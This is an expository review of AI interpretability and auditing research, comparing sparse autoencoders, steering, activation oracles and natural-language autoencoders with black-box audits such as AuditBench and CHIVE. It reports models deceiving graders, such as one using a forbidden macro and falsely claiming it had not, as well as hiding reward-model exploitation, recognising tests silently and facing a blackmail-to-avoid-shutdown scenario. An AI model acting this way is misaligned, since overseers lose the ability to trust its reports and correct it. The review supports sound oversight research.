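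This is probably the strongest theoretical support for relying on behaviour, because it means that an agent's choices can reveal a great deal about what it has learned, without access to its activations. But Richens and colleagues prove that the method recovers nothing from an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results. They also note that the recovered probabilities may not show which of two linked variables causes the other. The medical example depends on this kind of causal knowledge, because the second drug changes blood pressure without changing whatever normally goes with it. So watching an agent pursue many goals in one environment cannot replace watching it after the environment has changed.

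A third reply is that people are black boxes too, as Chater and Myers pointed out. A doctor who has never treated anyone on the second drug also has beliefs about it that her record doesn't reveal. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes supporting work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) took a middle position and recommended that, for now, AI systems should meet a standard of explanation similar to the one people meet.

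Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces Zerilli and colleagues' argument to two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them. Even if we accept the first, there are good reasons to doubt the second. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. One reason for a higher standard is scale. A doctor's mistake about a drug affects her own patients, but if a widely used model is wrong, every hospital that relies on it may make the same mistake at once.

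## What does interpretability reveal, and how reliable is it?

Developers try to keep models from giving out dangerous information, but users can get around the safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks, and the only way to learn that a jailbreak exists is to find one that works. A behavioural test reveals a model's dangerous knowledge only if someone asks in the right way. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that looking inside a model might let people block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge it has.

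Amodei also writes, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, that without understanding the mechanisms "we cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour. This claim is too strong for common misbehaviour, which OpenAI forecast fairly well without that understanding. It is more plausible for information a model has but does not reveal, or for a motive that has not yet shown in its behaviour. Whether interpretability can find these depends on its tools.

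### Splitting activations into features

At each step, a layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. The usual hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so the concepts overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. Its input is one list of activations, h, and its output is a set of strengths, a₁ to aₙ, for a large number of "features":

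h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned. Training rewards the autoencoder for getting the sum close to h and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. For the activations from a question about Dallas, for example, a feature for Texas might be strong.

The autoencoder's features come without labels. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a person or another model names each feature after looking at the texts in which it is most active. The usual test of a name is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. But a name can pass this test by describing something that often occurs alongside what the feature represents, and then fail on different kinds of text.

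### From correlates to causes

Even a correctly named feature may have no effect on the model's answer. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might represent Texas but still get "Austin" from a memorised link between the two cities. Anthropic researchers tested this in Claude Haiku 3.5 by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. The model answered "Sacramento", so the feature did affect the answer. Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of intervention the best available standard. They add that the features came from a substitute model built to imitate Haiku, and that each such analysis takes a lot of human work.

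Changing activations to alter behaviour is called *steering*. A simple way to do it is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, take the difference between the activations, v, and add it while the model does something else:

new h = h + αv

Steering takes a direction and a strength α as input, and its output is the model's resulting behaviour. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a direction from a single pair of prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, reports that the model had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's tests. When the researchers subtracted the direction for being tested, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

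This shows that the change in activations caused the change in behaviour, but the direction may represent more than "this is a test". Changing the activations could also have affected something else, such as the model's caution. The DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

### Asking another model about the activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered whether a text was positive, what the model's instructions were, and which words came just before or after the activations.

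The team then tried the oracles on models with secrets. One group of models played the game Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. Using activations from conversations that didn't contain the word, the oracles named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative, including black-box methods.

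Later tests were less encouraging. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a judge classed 49.4% of an oracle's answers as vague or generic. The researchers also collected 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared both when a model had all the information for a problem and when some was missing. The activations behind each fragment differed between the two situations, but the oracle gave the same answer in both for 53 of the 54 fragments, and it never detected the missing information.

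One reason may be *text inversion*, in which the oracle recovers nearby words from the activations and bases its answer on them. When this happens, an overseer learns nothing from a correct answer that they couldn't learn from the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination after changes to the training data.

### Turning activations into text

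Unlike an oracle, which requires someone to think of the right question, a *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation vector (one list of activations) without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. A "verbaliser" turns the activations into a few short snippets of text, and a "reconstructor" tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone.

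Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. In the second stage, the guesses are no longer needed. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activations, ĥ, are close to the originals, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

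FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

This score doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable, so the team checked them in other ways. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two copies weren't exchanging information in a hidden code.

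The team also used edited explanations for steering. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead. However, steering towards "mouse" might produce that word even if the model had not planned a rhyme.

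Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. Random steering had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like a new instruction. In that case, the experiment would show that the activations affect the choice, but not that they contain a belief. The experiment was also fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce the behaviour on Anthropic's public service.

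### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found some. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the explanations led to a prediction the team could check without relying on the explanations themselves.

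In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The transcript doesn't show whether it overlooked the tool's result or deliberately misreported it. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. References to deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

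The team also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, the researchers took explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% in a test of destructive coding and under 1% in ordinary conversations. In the destructive coding test, the model never said it suspected it was being tested.

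Counting a transcript as aware if any of its 50 explanations mentions a test seems likely to produce false alarms. If just 1 in 1,000 explanations wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, at least in those conversations. The measure also changed as expected when the team steered the model towards or away from awareness of tests, and it tended to fall when the tests became more realistic.

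Šekrst and Geld object that activations representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond the same way. This seems right, so the results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use more often than it says, but weaker evidence that it believes someone is testing it. The percentages also aren't a count of such beliefs, because the measure misses some cases. In the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model openly stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one test or condition with another.

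### Searching for a hidden motive

The team next tried the method on an auditing benchmark with a known answer. Researchers had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate and concealed the reason. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits.

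Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had a natural-language autoencoder and in under 3% when it had only other tools, so most attempts failed even with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's explanations helped the agent connect the habits to a common motive but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not the idea of exploiting reward models. When the agent could search the early training data, which contained made-up documents about the flaws, an ordinary text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

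### How much of the text is true

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the explanations produced by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that between 76% and 93% of the specific claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text that the model was reading. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other names. Yet a separate model that saw only the explanations could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

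An unsupported claim could still be right about the model, since a model can plan to write "rabbit" before anything in the text shows it. But this doesn't justify the invented names. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for their themes and gives more weight to claims that recur. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows why details are a problem, using one autoencoder's reconstructor as a stand-in for a human overseer. The reconstructor picked the right explanation over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one false claim, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given just 35 comparisons. But an overseer usually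 needs the detail, such as whether an agent thinking about a customer's files means to archive or delete them.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time and found that reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed claims that mattered. However, the explanations seem to draw on more than nearby words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an autoencoder to three versions of one model, each with a different secret word. The same text produced three different explanations, which text inversion can't account for.

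### Whether there is only one explanation

Several explanations can fit the same internals, just as different agents can behave identically in tests. Méloux and colleagues (ICLR 2025) studied this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations, all of which passed the field's usual tests.

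In a 2026 experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found something similar. It repeated Anthropic's training with a small Qwen model, but told Claude to make its initial guesses false. 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally. A nearly equal score therefore doesn't show that two explanations are equally true.

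The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for larger models. Even the normally trained autoencoder made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time, while Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did so 64% of the time for themes and 24% for details. Both small autoencoders also tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation vector.

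Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people can use it to predict and control the model. This is a sensible standard for oversight, as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions about new conditions. If their predictions match only for the conditions already tested, the overseer has the same problem as the hospital whose AI could have either of two internal models. Steering can help because it lets researchers create internal states that no test prompt has produced and see which explanation predicts the result.

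### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is behavioural evidence, but the model also reads it as it continues, so it can be part of the process that produces the answer. This is why editing the text sometimes changes what the model does. On a task at the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down some intermediate steps.

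The text can still omit what decided the answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* uses about 200 questions on which Qwen 3 32B reliably switched its answer when a hint revealed what the user preferred. In the cases examined, its reasoning gave arguments for the new answer and didn't mention the preference. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the arguments had persuaded the model. As with Wang's headlines, comparing the answers with and without the hint reveals the influence.

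A more worrying example comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The visible text contained no reasoning about this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations of the model's activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. Models can also fail to follow their own reasoning. Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated the correct answer to a problem several times in its reasoning but kept giving a different one, such as 48 instead of 24.

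Written reasoning is still useful to monitors, such as OpenAI's grader for dishonesty, but a newer model's reasoning may reveal less, as GPT-6 Astra's did. Šekrst and Geld see the same weakness in natural-language autoencoders. In both cases, training produces words that accompany a process, and people then treat those words as a report on the process.

### Nanda's case for a mix of methods

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to think interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor black-box methods would provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems. He accepts that a deceptive model could say whatever its overseers want to hear, but thinks people who distrust behavioural evidence for this reason hold interpretability to a lower standard.

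Nanda's main reasons are that the tools make errors and miss things, that researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and that failing to find deception doesn't prove it is absent. Natural-language autoencoders have all these problems. They leave 20–40% of the variation in activations unexplained, each one reads a single layer, and nobody can directly observe the beliefs their outputs seem to describe. Nanda adds that a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

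He therefore favours combining methods that fail in different cases. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal check each miss 20% of dangerous agents. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of dangerous agents get past both, but if they miss the same agents, 20% still do. Even an unreliable tool can therefore be worth adding. But catching 99.9% of dangerous agents would take five such checks with completely unrelated failures, and it is hard to imagine the failures being unrelated when one agent is trying to evade all five.

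Nanda kept to this view in an interview with 80,000 Hours later that year. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised Nanda's position as being that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers used to detect one property in a model's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team explained that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge methods by their results on practical tasks. It had also cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

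*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that chasing results on such tasks crowds out real understanding, and that natural-language autoencoders provide neither. Nobody can trace which part of an activation vector led to an explanation, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. Both criticisms are fair, but the malformed training data shows that an unreliable explanation can still lead investigators to something they can verify. Such investigation takes time, and the explanations take a lot of computation, at roughly 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so for now the method is better suited to investigating a suspicious run than to watching every agent as it works.

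## Which approach does better in direct tests?

Researchers have compared behavioural and white-box evidence in two kinds of test. In one, an auditor tries to find a behaviour or goal that someone has hidden in a model. In the other, a predictor forecasts how a model will respond to an input it hasn't yet received, such as an edited prompt. An overseer needs to do both well, because it is hard to forecast a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

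### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

An alignment audit looks for hidden or unintended behaviour or goals in a model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the kind of hidden motive that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used to test their autoencoder. The model had learned that reward models make 52 particular mistakes. Anthropic trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the other five. This is good evidence that it had a general goal rather than just 47 separate habits.

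Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After they had explored it freely for a while, Anthropic showed them one of the 52 habits and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams found the answer. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and noticed that one of the features it activated was also active on training documents about reward models' mistakes. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence turned up those documents equally well, so this success doesn't show that interpretability does better.

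The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the investigation started from an odd act, such as adding chocolate to an omelette. Searching the training data for that recipe turns up only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward models' mistakes. Anthropic switched these features on and off and confirmed that they were causing the model to add chocolate.

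Black-box methods also uncovered a surprising amount. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When an auditor wrote the opening of the model's answer to look like private notes, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from just four teams, which also had different levels of access to the model. This problem was solvable because a small set of training documents explained everything, and real problems may not have such a set.

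In July 2025, Anthropic repeated the audit using AI agents as auditors, since an agent can start again without remembering the answer. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and searches of the training data were again the most useful tools. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same audit to develop the agents.

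### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran this kind of contest on a much larger scale in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model has only praise for Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation.

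Four models learned each behaviour, making 56 models in total. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. All 56 also had training, in a weaker or stronger form, that made them less likely to admit to the behaviour.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target, change the target's instructions and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, including chat alone, and ran each set 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

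Three of the black-box tools take the target out of its usual role. *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the target's answer. *User sampling* has the target write the user's next message. *Text completion* has it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the "assisted" versions of these tools, another model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all and gave the auditor the results.

| Tools | Success rate |
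|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

(The team's first write-up, from March 2026, gave about 37% for chat alone.) The assistance mattered, because without it the same three tools did no better than chat.

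Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the team had trained the target model. Among models with the weaker training against admitting their behaviour, the success rate for those that had learned it from documents rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. For those that had learned it from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. When the training against admitting the behaviour was stronger, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

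A white-box tool had its most striking success with a model that argues against AI regulation. In the first write-up, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the auditor never identified this behaviour with chat alone, but did so in 88% of runs with an activation oracle. The revised paper reports one success in 16 runs without the oracle and 14 in 16 with it. But the auditor also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with assisted prefilling, and in 15 of 16 with assisted text completion, so it didn't need to look inside the model.

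None of the white-box tools helped the auditor with the models that praise Anthropic's researchers. Only assisted user sampling, a black-box tool, helped, and it revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models. The tool had the models write users' messages, and they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then checked how the models treated such people.

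Many people couldn't use these black-box tools, though, because ordinary chat services usually don't let users remove the chat format or have the model write the user's messages. A brokerage customer would be limited to something like the auditor's chat, which failed almost two thirds of the time.

### Why good evidence often didn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model judge, without an auditor, whether the tools' outputs contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits. The team calls this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found several reasons for it.

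Sometimes the auditor barely used the tool it was given. It never tried unassisted text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

The auditor could also have the right evidence and fail to interpret it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

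Black-box evidence had the same problem. Petri, an automated tool that tests models in difficult scenarios, correctly described a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably make fewer such mistakes. The success rates therefore show how well each tool works with a fairly weak auditor, and we can't tell from them which kind of tool would gain more from a stronger auditor.

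### Biases in medical answers

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026; not the Wang of the trading study) planted biases in the medical decisions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their versions of the model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. The auditor, an agent running on Google's Gemma 4, started with ten biased answers and had 15 turns to work out what was wrong. Another model then scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

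Across 163 models, black-box audits were more successful when the model's written reasoning openly used the patient's race, gender or age more often (rank correlation 0.79). This suggests that black-box audits work well mainly when a model's written reasoning reveals its bias. Part of the correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since auditors found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

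All three white-box tools in the study improved audits of models with the racial bias. For the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the average score by 0.21 points. So the tools were most useful on the racial bias, which was already the easiest to find. AuditBench shows a similar pattern. This is discouraging because overseers most need help with behaviours that are hard to find.

An auditor who already suspects a racial bias doesn't have to rely on the model's reasoning, because changing only the patient's race will reveal the bias, as with the loan applications. The question then is how well the auditor can predict the effect of such a change.

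### Predicting a decision from ten examples

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested prediction with 720 small models, each trained to follow a hidden rule. A model might receive ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on only one to four of them. The predictor saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict others. Some models had learned to explain their real rule, others had learned to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant facts, and the rest had no training in explaining their decisions.

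The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Training in explanation | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best white-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| True explanation | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False explanation | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked at least as well as white-box methods, which examine its internals. A false explanation made the predictions slightly worse than no explanation, and in this case the best white-box method had a real advantage. That method uses gradients, which measure how much the decision would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. The other white-box methods, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably improve the predictions.

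Zhong and colleagues found out why by checking what each method's scores depended on. The gradient scores were higher for facts that the hidden rule used. Most other methods' scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. A method can therefore correctly show that a model represents a car's colour without helping to predict whether the model will buy the car.

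The gain from gradients is modest. A simple program that used no white-box information but assumed the rule was a decision tree got 78.5% right on the models with false explanations, almost matching the best white-box method. The predictor also couldn't choose which ten decisions to see. Someone who could change one fact at a time would learn which facts matter without gradients.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

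The rules in *Pando* are artificial, and real models do odd things for reasons that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a test from such behaviour with a method called CHIVE. The main test works as follows:

1. Run a model on several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have an investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
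3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. The model gives 30 new answers to each edited prompt, and another model counts how many still show the behaviour.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation, and keep only the convincing cases.
5. Show a separate predictor the original conversation and one of the edits, and ask how likely it is that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points.

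In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than the first value, then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the values "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently treated "max" as the highest possible result because of its name.

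A rate near 50% based on 30 answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small changes could be noise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as mattering only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as not mattering if the rate changed by at most 15. They excluded edits that fell in between and edits that changed several things at once.

Some predictors had only the transcript. Others could also send up to five requests to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how often, for Gemma, a predictor assigned a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

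| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The team got the same result with a second target model and with different numbers of requests. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, without success. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

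This comparison is close to the one needed to apply Zhou, Casares and colleagues' definition of unpredictability. Adding activation readings gave the predictor more information but didn't reduce its errors.

### Why the readings didn't help

The tools did change the predictor's answers. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a program that can't write text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that can write from those that can't, so the predictor correctly became more confident that the reminder would make no difference.

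In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame and that changing the default wouldn't matter.

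With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. These changes roughly cancelled out.

The main problem was that the descriptions hardly ever connected cause and effect. They usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both in the transcript. The autoencoder's output included the claim that the detail caused the behaviour for only three (0.6%) of a sample of 479 edits that mattered. Information about the cause may be present in the activations in a form that current tools don't extract, or it may be available only from the weights.

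These tools had done better on planted behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted secret can show up as something foreign to the conversation, such as the secret word in the Taboo game, so an auditor only has to notice what doesn't belong. The cause of Gemma's mistake, by contrast, was an ordinary part of the prompt, and nothing in the activations made it stand out.

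### What the CHIVE result leaves open

In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or a strange choice in a short story. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which would give the tools more to find. This is possible, but the tools' failure on easy questions would be an odd reason to trust them more on hard ones.

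Another caveat is that real audits lack ground truth. Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by making the edit and counting the results. An investigation costs only a dollar or two. Developers mostly use interpretability for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model privately believed it was being tested. A tool could be useful for detecting such a belief even if it couldn't predict the effect of an edit.

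Karvonen and colleagues reply that statements about beliefs often imply a prediction. Suppose a tool's output suggests a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction if it had known that bypassing it was forbidden. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence until somebody tests the claims by changing the prompt or the activations.

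The test also excluded steering, because changing the activations is close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. The result therefore counts against reading activations, not intervening on them.

The test also does not measure how well a tool suggests explanations. To examine this, the team took four puzzling behaviours, including the replies in Russian, that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with natural-language autoencoders. The team described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The autoencoders may still have saved time by pointing to one explanation, but a good guesser could probably have thought of it without them.

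### A monitor that shares the model's weights

A test from November 2026 is more favourable to methods that use a model's internals. The task in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) is to tell whether a transcript contains a known kind of misbehaviour, such as claiming to have run code or giving in to a user's opinion. Most of this misbehaviour arose without anyone planting it. The researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to also act as an "observer" that answers questions about what the model has done. The observer runs on the same weights, so it can use whatever the model computed while writing its answer.

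The score is again the share of pairs ranked correctly, here a transcript with misbehaviour against one without.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer with the same weights | 0.907 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.776 |

To test whether sharing the weights had helped, the team trained two larger models on the same questions and answers about Qwen. They scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The low scores may suggest that access to the model's own computations matters, but the training may also have worked badly on the larger models, since both did much worse than the ordinary monitor, which had no such training. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, neither was better at predicting its own behaviour.

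The advantage over reading the transcript also disappeared when the methods could reason before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the other model 0.822. The study covers a single model, which wrote its answers without visible reasoning, and one of the tests has only 40 examples. The result is promising for a kind of monitoring between self-report and interpretability, since the observer uses the model's internals but nobody can see how. A flaw in the model's training could also make the observer unreliable.

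### How planted behaviour differs from the real thing

Except for CHIVE and most of the observer study, these tests use behaviour that researchers planted, so they know the right answer. But the result can depend on how they planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery* using three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in small models by several methods and adjusted the training so that the models would show it about equally often.

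An auditor using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8% when the team had worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a real fault would develop. The rate was 16.3% when the team trained fresh models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. The best results also generally depended on comparing the model with a version from before the team planted the quirk, which may not exist for a new frontier model.

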